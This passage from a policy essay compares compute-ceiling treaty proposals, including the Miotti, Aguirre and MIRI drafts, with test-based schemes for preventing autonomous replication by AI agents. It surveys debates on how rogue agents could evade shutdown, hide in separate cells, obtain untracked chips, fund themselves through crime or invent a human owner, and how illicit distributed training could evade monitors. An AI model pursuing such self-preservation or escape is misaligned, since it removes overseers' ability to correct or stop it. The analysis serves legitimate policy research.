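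In September 2026 CeSIA and two partner organisations issued a further appeal, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). It asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, but does not name replication. It also welcomes a statement by more than 27 heads of state and government that AI should remain under human control, and urges all governments to open negotiations on international thresholds. A negotiator citing existing support for a line at ARA would have to rely mostly on texts from 2024.

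### Ceilings the argument could use

The treaty that Miotti drafted with Wasil in 2023 would give the argument a suitable legal form. States would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a model above the "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. The ban on possession is useful because copies of a rogue agent's weights could be on anybody's computer. States would also have to prepare and test emergency plans for halting a forbidden training run and for stopping a dangerous model from spreading. A conference in Geneva would review the threshold at least once a year, and a future agency could lift it if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely.

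The withdrawal clause fits the argument less well. It lets a state leave on six months' notice if that state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If the release of one self-sustaining model is irreversible, a single departing state with enough chips could undo the benefit of every other state's restraint.

The treaty text does not explain the choice of 10^24. It separately bans human-level AI, however little compute a developer uses. States could add a similar ban on models capable of ARA, which would cover models trained below the compute limit. But they would then face all the difficulties of testing for the capability.

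Aguirre's March 2025 proposal is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. The example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* combines the training limit of 10^27 FLOP with a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model. An H100 chip peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so the speed limit equals about 100,000 of them working as one system. Such a cluster would need nearly four months at full speed to reach the training limit. These limits would restrain giant systems, but an agent on a few rented chips would be far below the speed limit.

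Aguirre concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to pose acute risks. He addresses self-replicating systems separately, in a note where he recommends forbidding the development of both these systems and those designed to escape enclosure. In another note, he warns that if a company openly released a smarter-than-human model, people would have every motive to let loose self-reproducing agents that earn money for them.

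Another part of Aguirre's plan could do more about rogue agents than the training limit. AI chips could require regularly renewed permission to keep working, and whoever issued it could turn off a model by withholding renewal. If all available chips worked this way, people could recall a rogue agent, and premise 1 would be false. The agent could still look for hardware outside the scheme, such as consumer chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar "Compute Pause Button" for stopping training runs beyond a critical threshold, using export controls, licences or restrictions on the hardware itself. Governments could use such controls to enforce a limit chosen for any reason, including ARA.

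No known published proposal derives its compute threshold from ARA. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, and four of them give compute thresholds. It lists prohibitions at 10^24 FLOP for Scher and colleagues, 10^25 for a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 for both Aguirre and Miotti. The figure it gives for Miotti is a thousand times the one in the 2023 draft. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Governments that wanted a ceiling below ARA could use these proposals' legal and technical mechanisms, but they would have to estimate C* and choose the safety margins themselves.

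## The case for a lower ceiling that names no single capability

Governments could avoid estimating C* by setting the ceiling well below the training compute of existing models. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, took this approach in their draft agreement of November 2025. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No tester could apply that definition, so the draft has governments presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

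### What developers could still do

The draft sets a lower limit for post-training than for training a new model. Otherwise a developer could get around the ceiling by taking a large model from before the agreement and training it much further. Any training of such a model counts as post-training.

| Compute used in the run (FLOP) | First training run of a new model | Post-training, including all further training of older models |
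|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Declared, approved and monitored | Declared, approved and monitored |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Declared, approved and monitored | **Forbidden** |
| Above 10^24 | **Forbidden** | **Forbidden** |

People could keep running any model made before the agreement, however much compute was used to train it. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They thought governments could still prevent large modifications to these models, even if not their use.

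For a monitored run, the developer would give an international technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to check that the run used only methods on an approved list, then approve it in writing on site. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it found worrying capabilities. It could also authorise particular projects above 10^24 FLOP, for example in medicine or self-driving vehicles, unless either country vetoed them.

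The limits apply to a single run, so negotiators would still have to decide how to count several smaller runs on the same model.

### Why the ceiling is so low

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, published alongside the draft, begins its argument by noting that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or a model with any other dangerous capability.

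Scaling laws help little here, because they forecast only a model's prediction error. To predict a dangerous capability, a forecaster must link that error to a benchmark score, then show that the benchmark reflects what the model can do in the real world, a step that MIRI calls notoriously difficult. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. A company can assume this when it uses small experiments to forecast its next model, but a negotiator has to consider what anyone might build with methods that do not exist yet.

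MIRI also thought in 2025 that frontier AI models might be close to some of the capabilities it feared. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI found it plausible that AI systems would do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years.

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to "slam on the brakes". If the cliff is real, the comparison is a good reason to prefer a lower ceiling. But it leaves out the downsides of braking, and it doesn't show how low the ceiling should be, since on its own it would support 10^22 as readily as 10^24.

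The actual figure is based more on experience with existing models. MIRI estimates that two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It believed that even the larger frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so a ceiling at a quarter of the first total, or a fifth of the second, left some margin. A training run at the ceiling would cost about a million dollars.

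MIRI still describes the ceiling as a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement starts. A second gamble is that runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody monitors, would be too small to produce one even if people secretly developed better methods after that date.

### Freezing the methods

Better methods would make a fixed ceiling less restrictive over time, so the draft also limits research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training spread over many unmonitored sites. In the inequality L < C* / g^T, this amounts to holding g close to 1, so that the ceiling would not have to keep falling.

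The authors call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but can't see how the agreement would work without it. Even steady progress, which they put at about threefold a year, would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed sevenfold. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

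Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. They also estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so the freeze depends on expertise remaining scarce. MIRI acknowledges that the freeze would be harder to verify if AI systems able to do AI research became widespread.

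Methods would also keep improving until the agreement came into force, which MIRI expected to take one or two years. If efficiency tripled each year, the margin between 10^24 FLOP and the two models above would disappear in 15 to 18 months. MIRI has since suggested that developers catching up with the frontier may be improving their efficiency 60-fold a year. A delay therefore weakens the ceiling even if the number in the agreement stays the same.

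### Is the line arbitrary?

A critic could reasonably say that 10^24 FLOP is just a round number. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper connected with Miotti's draft treaty, had already recommended it as the initial threshold for a moratorium, when developers could get much less out of the same compute. A threshold that stays the same through two years of rapid progress cannot match the danger very closely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also lists thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP from other authors and campaigners, though not all of these are bans.

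MIRI concedes much of this. It calls the thresholds its current best guess, says it isn't tied to them, and wants negotiators to give them much more thought. It defends them by arguing that wasting valuable technology with a ceiling that is too low is a smaller mistake than risking an irreversible catastrophe with one that is too high.

Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits are common in arms control because they prevent disputes over vague wording, and that some were set below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The precedent supports using a number, but admirals could predict what a ship of a given tonnage could do better than anyone can predict what a model trained with a given number of FLOP can do.

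Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. The authors see this requirement as protection against pressure to relax the rules. It would also let either country block a reduction when a ceiling had become too high.

Critics can also object that the ceiling gives up too much. MIRI grants that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. They expect the halt might have to last for decades.

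Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep the models they already have, and that research on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue. The loss would be small at first, because the exempt models include some much stronger than the ceiling allows, but it would grow as people missed improvements they might otherwise have had. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction enough to justify that loss. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that dangerous systems would emerge slowly enough for governments to react, has little reason to accept a ceiling below the level of models already in everyday use.

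### What changed in 2026

MIRI did not change the FLOP thresholds in 2026. Its *Summary* (2026) gives them in May, and *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, repeats them in August. By MIRI's reasoning, the margin below the 2025 models had shrunk in the meantime.

It did revise the rule on which chip clusters owners must place under monitoring. The original rule covered any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s, which would need 730 days to reach the ceiling. MIRI considered this "unprecedentedly long" for a training run and thought somebody might notice it.

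An evader could go faster by dividing one run among thousands of small sites, each below the registration limit, and combining their results over the internet. The draft already prohibited this, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny any link to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates such runs by extrapolating from published experiments to much larger networks. The revised rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the total in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that the added limit nearly doubles the evader's costs and requires five times as many sites, which makes discovery more likely.

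### What it would do about autonomous replication

MIRI's explanation of its thresholds does not mention autonomous replication. If the agreement prevented ARA, it would do so as a side effect of stopping more capable models in general. The ceiling would prevent ARA in new models if C* was still above 10^24 FLOP when the research freeze began and stayed there. Governments could sign without proving this, but they could not promise one another that the ceiling would prevent ARA.

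Monitoring would provide a second safeguard. The technical body could test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the draft would not prevent it from using replication tasks like those in *RepliBench*. If a model did well, the body could pause similar runs and propose a lower ceiling. It would get no such warning from runs below 10^22 FLOP, because developers would not have to declare them.

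Scaffolding is harder to control. The approved list covers methods that change a model's parameters and excludes prompting. Scher and colleagues do want to restrict research on inference methods that make AI more capable, and would have the technical body watch for new ways to get better performance from old models. But anyone can write scaffolding on an ordinary computer, so an inspector watching data centres would not see that work.

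The proposed agreement would be weakest against ARA if one of the models it exempts proved capable of it. The agreement is meant to take effect before anyone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because once such a system exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more intrusive measures. If rogue agents are as dangerous as Segerie fears, a model capable of ARA is such a system. Yet people could lawfully keep running the exempt model and fine-tune it with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Inspectors might detect rogue copies in large data centres, if they could distinguish them from permitted uses of the same model, but groups of chips below the registration limit would remain unmonitored.

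The draft's withdrawal terms suit the argument about ARA better than those in Miotti's treaty. To leave, a state would have to give twelve months' notice instead of six and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, so it could not simply withdraw and start a forbidden run.

New evidence would also affect a ceiling tied to ARA differently. If evaluators showed convincingly that models trained with 10^25 FLOP could not survive without people, even with the best possible scaffolding, governments that had promised only to stay below ARA could raise their limit. Scher and colleagues would have little reason to support raising theirs, because a model that cannot pay for its own server might still speed up AI research inside the company that runs it. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI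 systems pursue the goals people intend.

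## The case that autonomous replication is the wrong capability to target

Commenters on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* debated whether ARA deserves so much attention. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called it "just not a very compelling threat model", meaning an account of how AI would cause a disaster. He made an exception for superintelligent agents, whose escape would be "pretty terrible". His criticism covers models of roughly human ability or slightly above, which a ceiling below ARA would forbid first. Those who replied to Ngo included Segerie, Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely when their goals are uncertain.

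### Few resources and many pursuers

Ngo expects rogue agents to operate at the fringes of society, evading people trying to find them and shut them down. Companies would be deliberately running millions of other models, some of them perhaps just as untrustworthy, and giving them sensitive work such as developing the next generation of AI. Those models would already have the computing power and access that a rogue agent would struggle to get. Ngo would therefore focus on AI systems that could subvert important institutions from within.

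Growth would also expose a rogue agent. Ngo argues that agents spending millions of dollars on computing would amount to a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways to detect. The crimes that brought in the money might be hard to prevent, but Ngo thinks it would be relatively easy to stop the agents from spending it on chips.

This assumes that people would try. One commenter put the chance of a very cautious response, in which people hunt down all autonomous AI systems, at only about 60 per cent. The commenter knew of no law in any country against an autonomous agent that otherwise behaved legally. Removing such agents everywhere would require dozens of governments to cooperate, or some of them to carry out cyber operations in other countries. If the agents behaved like small businesses and did no obvious harm, governments might never try to remove them.

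Wijk doubted that even a determined hunt would find every agent. Many powerful chips, including those in gaming computers, are untracked, and agents could pay people to obtain them. Another commenter had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without an identity check. Wijk imagined agents organized into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, and noted that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely. Wijk thought none of this would require superhuman ability, though parts of it would be challenging.

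Wijk qualified the claim by saying that governments could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's chips, and that surviving would not in itself enable the agents to take over or cause significant damage. This is compatible with most of what Ngo wrote, because Ngo was mainly discussing how large a rogue population could become, while Wijk was discussing whether people could reduce it to zero. If both are right, the premise that nobody can recall such a model still holds, but the harm it would do looks much smaller. Segerie suggested that people might be stuck with an agent that was "pretty annoying" and killed some of them. Ngo replied that this harm was very small compared with the benefits of AI.

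Pursuit and scarce resources are therefore reasons to think rogue agents would be less dangerous. The comparison with models that companies run on purpose affects only which danger to address first, because the danger from those models does not reduce the danger from rogue agents. One commenter likened dismissing rogue agents on this basis to a man dismissing a snake bite because the hand grenade he is holding will kill him first.

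Evaluators have since given the other danger more attention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents that AI developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Nonproliferation would hardly address these risks, because the agents never need to leave the company. A compute ceiling would at least limit how capable new agents could become, so someone who shares Ngo's priorities could still support a ceiling for a different reason.

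Another commenter asked whether the first rogue agent might be a valuable warning if it was too weak to kill everyone. Segerie was mainly unsure whether such a warning would come in time. A ceiling that prevented weak agents from escaping would also prevent people from learning from them. That would be a real loss if governments could contain the early agents, but otherwise the lesson would come too late to be of much use.

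### Keeping up with the laboratories

Ngo also argues that a rogue agent would become obsolete. To stay relevant, it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less computing power. Suppose the laboratories' methods and hardware together became six times as effective each year, and the agent's three times. The laboratories' relative advantage would then double every year, and defenders could use the newer systems to find the older one. Ngo compares worrying about ARA to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons.

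An agent might not have to do all this research itself. Commenters pointed out that one with good hacking skills could steal computing power or the laboratories' latest advances. Segerie accepted Ngo's point that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design, but expected human programmers to do much of the designing. Open-source developers already look for ways to shrink models and spread them across several machines, and they would have strong commercial reasons to build better agents. A rogue agent could use whatever they published.

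Greenblatt objected that the laboratories might not keep racing. If models turned out to be badly misaligned, people might want to slow development down, and rogue agents could then catch up. The agents could be harder to stop than a company, because a company needs human employees whom governments can track, whereas agents capable of AI research would supply their own skilled labour. Greenblatt guessed that quite powerful AI systems at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work.

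Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also restrict rogue agents, and that the more labour the agents employed, the easier they would be to detect. Greenblatt put the chance that this was right at perhaps 60 per cent, which was too low to "feel totally fine about the situation". Cutting off the agents completely might be much harder than slowing the companies.

A compute ceiling is a slowdown of this kind, so Ngo's point about obsolescence is much weaker under a working treaty. An agent that escaped before the treaty took effect would have years in which its opponents' models barely improved. But the treaty would also give governments registers of chips and inspectors in data centres, which would make it harder for the agent to operate. Rogue agents could be more or less dangerous under a ceiling than without one, depending on which effect is larger, and the exchange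 between Ngo and Greenblatt does not settle that.

### A warning that other tests may give sooner

According to Ngo, researchers introduced ARA as a benchmark that roughly tracked more dangerous abilities and was easier to measure, but people later began to treat it as a danger in itself. Ngo reported that Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where ARC Evals began, had told him that he regretted how far this had gone. This report is second-hand and does not include Christiano's reasons. Wijk's comments are better evidence, because Wijk wrote the fullest definition of ARA and yet declined to defend the idea that "somewhat dumb AI agents" causing a massive disaster by copying themselves should be a main focus.

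Greenblatt did not find ARA that compelling as a threat on its own, but considered it "a reasonable threshold to use to (somewhat) bound danger". Greenblatt argued that a model that cannot keep itself running has few ways to do great harm independently. The main reason for keeping ARA as a boundary was the self-improvement that might follow. Once a model can keep itself running, a moderate ability to improve itself would make the situation frightening, and testers would find it difficult to rule out that ability because there are so many ways to improve.

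Ngo agreed that ruling out ARA rules out most danger, but thought this was because ARA is such a low bar. Most people could buy computing power, whereas the more plausible catastrophes require expert or superhuman hacking. Greenblatt thought ARA would require the skills of a decent software engineer. Ngo conceded that this was probably right, but still expected a significant gap between ARA and real danger.

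A limit based on autonomous replication could also miss dangerous models. Wijk had suggested that if a model clearly lacked the security skills to avoid being shut down, this would be a fairly strong argument that it posed no threat. Greenblatt pointed out that the same model could do serious damage using access its developer had given it. Wijk accepted this and restricted the claim to rogue agents operating independently. A failed replication test is therefore little reassurance about the models Ngo worries about most.

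Tests for other capabilities may also make a replication test unnecessary. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six capabilities that should oblige developers to adopt strong safeguards, even if doing so is very burdensome. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. He says he left out some capabilities because another tripwire already served as a good proxy or early warning for them. This may be why replication is not on the list, but he does not discuss it by name.

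A second possible reason is his requirement that the damage remain very high even after society has reacted to early incidents. He looks for a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. He suggests that large-scale fraud might fail this test, because banks would respond to the first cases by investing in detection. Rogue agents that supported themselves through fraud would face the same response.

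Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, would watch for automated AI research instead of autonomous replication. He expects AI to automate its own field before most others, because developers are likely to train for it directly and can quickly see whether an experiment worked. Automated AI research could also produce many other dangers at once. Clymer and colleagues also focus their proposed safeguards on it. Anthropic's current policy similarly has a threshold for automated research but none for replication.

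In reply to Ngo, Segerie admitted that the essay's language about a point of no return and the need for a treaty had been "a bit too much". Segerie still wanted a line before AI reached human level, and called ARA "one of the last arbitrary red lines before everything accelerates". Here Segerie defends ARA as a convenient place to stop, which is a weaker claim than saying that crossing the line would itself be a disaster.

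The effect on a ceiling depends on which capability needs the least compute. Let C_R be the smallest amount that could produce a model able to automate AI research, and C_H the amount for a model capable of catastrophic hacking. A ceiling L meant to prevent all three capabilities must satisfy

L < min(C*, C_R, C_H).

Showing that ARA is the wrong target is not enough to show that a ceiling based on it is too strict. If automated research needs less compute than ARA, a ceiling just below C* would be too high, and targeting automated research, as the sceptics prefer, would require a lower one. If ARA needs the least compute of the three, a ceiling just below C* would prevent the other two as well, but it would also forbid models that could replicate and do little else. Someone who considers those models harmless could drop C* from the list and raise the ceiling to just below the next lowest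 figure.

### Copies that work for an owner

Another commenter made the opposite objection, that a line at ARA would come too late. The commenter argued that AI systems will be able to replicate and adapt with people's help before they can do so alone, and called this non-autonomous replication and adaptation. For example, a company sells an AI service at a profit and rents more servers to expand. It lets the system learn from its own results and change in whatever way earns more. Setting up servers is tedious, so the company then has the system rent them and start new copies, though staff can still shut down any copies that malfunction.

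The commenter found this slightly less alarming than ARA because the company's managers have legal authority over the copies. They found it more alarming in another way, because no red line forbids any of these steps and companies had already taken each of them separately. The complaint implies that governments should watch profitable self-copying businesses, though the commenter proposed no specific rule.

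The same comment contains an economic argument against ARA. Suppose a copy earns r dollars an hour and costs c to run. As long as r is greater than c, companies have a reason to start more copies, and this competition lowers r or raises the price of computing until the two are about equal. A rogue agent has the same costs plus an extra amount h for hiding and for working without contracts or a bank account. Its profit is then

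r − (c + h) ≈ −h,

so it loses money on every hour of honest work. If this is right, ordinary competition would starve most rogue agents before the police had to look for them.

The argument fails for an agent that steals its computing power, and it is weak for one that does illegal work, because lawful companies do not compete for that work. Qu, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that crime pays better. They add that an agent could survive by making a profit in one narrow field, or only some of the time. Competition therefore makes a large number of law-abiding rogue agents less likely, and makes the rogue agents that remain more likely to be criminal.

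Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to full independence. At the first, a person pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but depends on one hosting company. At the third, it can start new copies faster than people can remove them, and at the fourth, it can also revise its own code and strategies as conditions change. The researchers expect developers to favour early versions that pay them a share of the income. If all the copies use one wallet, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the money. If each copy keeps its own funds and passes on only the surplus, the developer still profits but has less control. If the owner of such a business lost interest or disappeared, the copies could become a rogue population without any improvement in the model.

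Early versions of agents that fund and replicate themselves already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. Most such projects rely on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies, and Qu and colleagues consider this reliance fragile. Agents could also take on freelance work, but a project is profitable only if the client pays more than the agent spends on it. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues noted a lack of thorough tests that measured both the payment and the spending.

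Requiring every agent to have a human owner would help only while the owner was real and paying attention. Hu and Fangting explore this through a fictional technical standard dated 2035, under which agents pass to an heir when their owner dies. In their scenario, an agent invents a human owner, hires people to pass the identity checks and inherits itself. The scenario doesn't show how likely this is, but a real rule would have the same weakness.

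A ceiling just below C* would leave most of these businesses lawful, because a person can do whatever the model cannot, so the model needs less training compute. Spore.fun began in 2024, so a ceiling low enough to prevent every such system would also ban models that people have used for years. While an owner exists, governments have other options, such as licensing the business or holding the owner liable for what the copies do. Qu and colleagues also suggest a power to freeze or seize an agent's funds, though they acknowledge that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level.

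## The case that training compute is the wrong thing to limit

A person can fear rogue agents as much as Segerie does and still reject a compute ceiling. Some critics think compute is too poor a guide to what a model can do. Others think governments could block replication more directly, with less damage to useful AI. Two papers from 2024 are still the usual starting points for the doubts about compute, and supporters of compute thresholds wrote one of them.

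### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Compute is linked to prediction error, error to capabilities, and capabilities to risk, but each link is loose. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, with independent errors, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8^3). Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with emergencies.

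Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should have light, provisional consequences. A regulator can require notification, tests or a temporary precaution when training compute passes a threshold, then use the test results to decide what the developer must do. They compare this to ecological assessments in the United States, where officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and investigate thoroughly only if it does.

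A ceiling on training compute bases the most severe consequence on a crude measure. Heim and Koessler also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, so that they affect fewer models. The treaty drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues instead set their ceiling at a tenth of the compute at which the EU starts to require safety tests, even though a ceiling is the stricter requirement. Their defenders have to argue that other things are not equal, because nobody could undo the release of a self-sustaining agent.

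Later legal work has mostly continued to treat thresholds as a filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as a way to pre-select models for evaluation, reporting and incident monitoring. But a fixed filter is getting harder to use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26, which could overwhelm regulators. Strong models may also fall below the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's statement that most of its recent models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Raising the threshold would reduce regulators' work, but more strong models would fall below it.

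### Doubts about the measure itself

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the compute thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

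Hooker attributes much of recent progress to better data and optimisation, and gives examples of small models that beat far larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. But these examples compare parameter counts, and a small model trained on much more data can use as much compute as a large one. They are therefore stronger evidence against limiting parameter count than against limiting training compute.

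Hooker recommends replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile is a sensible way to choose models for inspection because it keeps the inspectors' workload manageable. It would be a strange ceiling, though she does not propose it as one. If governments banned everything above the 95th percentile of last year's models, all of this year's lawful models would be below that line, so the limit would keep falling each year whether or not the models were dangerous.

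Heim and Koessler agreed with Hooker that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but replied that her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds can and should do. They expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. This is a good defence of a threshold that triggers tests, but a weaker defence of a ceiling, which allows no further assessment of the model.

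Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* repeats that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain, and that smaller models now routinely outperform much larger ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up her critique and lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as ways to get more from a model with little or no extra training compute. MIRI starts from much the same uncertainty about which capabilities appear at which scale, but concludes that the ceiling should be very low. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't settle whether to use a compute ceiling or capability tests. The choice also depends on whether one mainly fears stopping harmless models, which favors tests, or making an irreversible mistake, which may still favor a ceiling.

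### Other quantities to limit

AI companies have begun to discuss limits based on pretraining loss, the prediction error of a model before post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

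One clear advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that a developer who finds a more efficient training method reaches the limit with fewer FLOP. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as writing code. A model could become much better at setting up servers without any change in its pretraining loss. To measure loss, inspectors would also need access to the model and an agreed set of texts, whereas they can estimate compute from chips and running time.

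*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check these disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI progress by doing AI research. Such a cap might also delay ARA but would not rule it out, because a company could still train a model capable of ARA within its allowance.

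### Measures aimed at replication itself

Governments could also leave training alone and make replication harder. The ladder described earlier shows where each measure would work. On rung 1, an AI system copies itself using weights and machines that people have supplied. On rung 2, it gains access to the weights and machines itself. On rung 3, it pays its own costs, and on rung 4, it survives opposition.

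| Measure | Rung it acts on | Effect once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, with power to stop a model | All four, if the tests cover them | None on that model |
| Protection of weights | 2 | None |
| Limits on open release | 2 | None on copies already downloaded |
| Identity checks at cloud and payment providers | 3 and 4 | Still useful |
| Faster repair of insecure machines | 2 and 4 | Still useful |

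Tests before release are the most flexible option, because a regulator can stop one model and approve another trained with the same compute. It makes sense to pair them with protection of the weights, since a regulator cannot withhold a model that someone has already stolen. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate compute before a run starts, so they can have strong security ready in time. Compute would then trigger security requirements without prohibiting any training run.

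A limit on open release would address the point of no return that Segerie describes, when a capable model's weights become public. A developer could still train the model and sell access to it. Governments could, for example, forbid publication of models trained above a certain amount of compute until testers had shown that the model could not sustain itself, even after fine-tuning and with good scaffolding. This would be much less restrictive than a ban on training, although researchers and small firms that depend on open-weight models would lose access to some of them. The main weakness is that a leak has the same result as publication, so the choice between this measure and a ceiling on training compute depends largely on whether companies can keep their weights secure.

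Identity checks would make it harder for an agent to open accounts, receive money and rent machines. They would also help on rung 4, because a company that finds one rogue account could look for others opened with the same documents. The checks stopped the models in the *RepliBench* tests, though they would not stop an agent with a human accomplice. They would have to cover small customers too, because an agent that needs only a few rented chips would never appear in a register of large training runs. Cloud companies would therefore have to verify many ordinary people to catch it.

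Fixing security flaws faster would leave agents fewer machines to steal and fewer places to hide. If a machine develops two serious flaws a year and its owner takes 30 days to fix each one, it is exposed for about 16 per cent of the year. If each repair took three days, it would be exposed for less than 2 per cent. Old devices that nobody maintains would remain exposed. Stronger AI could help with repairs, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or misused AI. A ceiling on training compute would deny defenders some of that help, but it would also deny attackers models that find flaws faster.

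These barriers could make a rogue population shrink even if each were imperfect. If each copy sets up 1.5 successors on average before someone removes it, the population grows. Identity checks that blocked 40 per cent of those successors would lower the average to 0.9, and the population would shrink. The barriers are better at keeping a population small than at eliminating it, because it could recover if the agents found one careless provider, and anyone with the weights could start a new one.

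### A current scheme based on tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for American legislation in November 2026. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he does want to slow it down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main provisions:

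- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
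- A much more capable model could not help to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Suppose testers found that a new model could install itself on rented machines and earn enough to keep paying for them. Under this scheme, the government could bar the company from releasing the model, or from using it at all. It could also let the company train an even larger model if the safeguards were good enough. A ceiling on training compute would have prevented the first model only if that model exceeded it, and would prevent the larger one however good the safeguards were.

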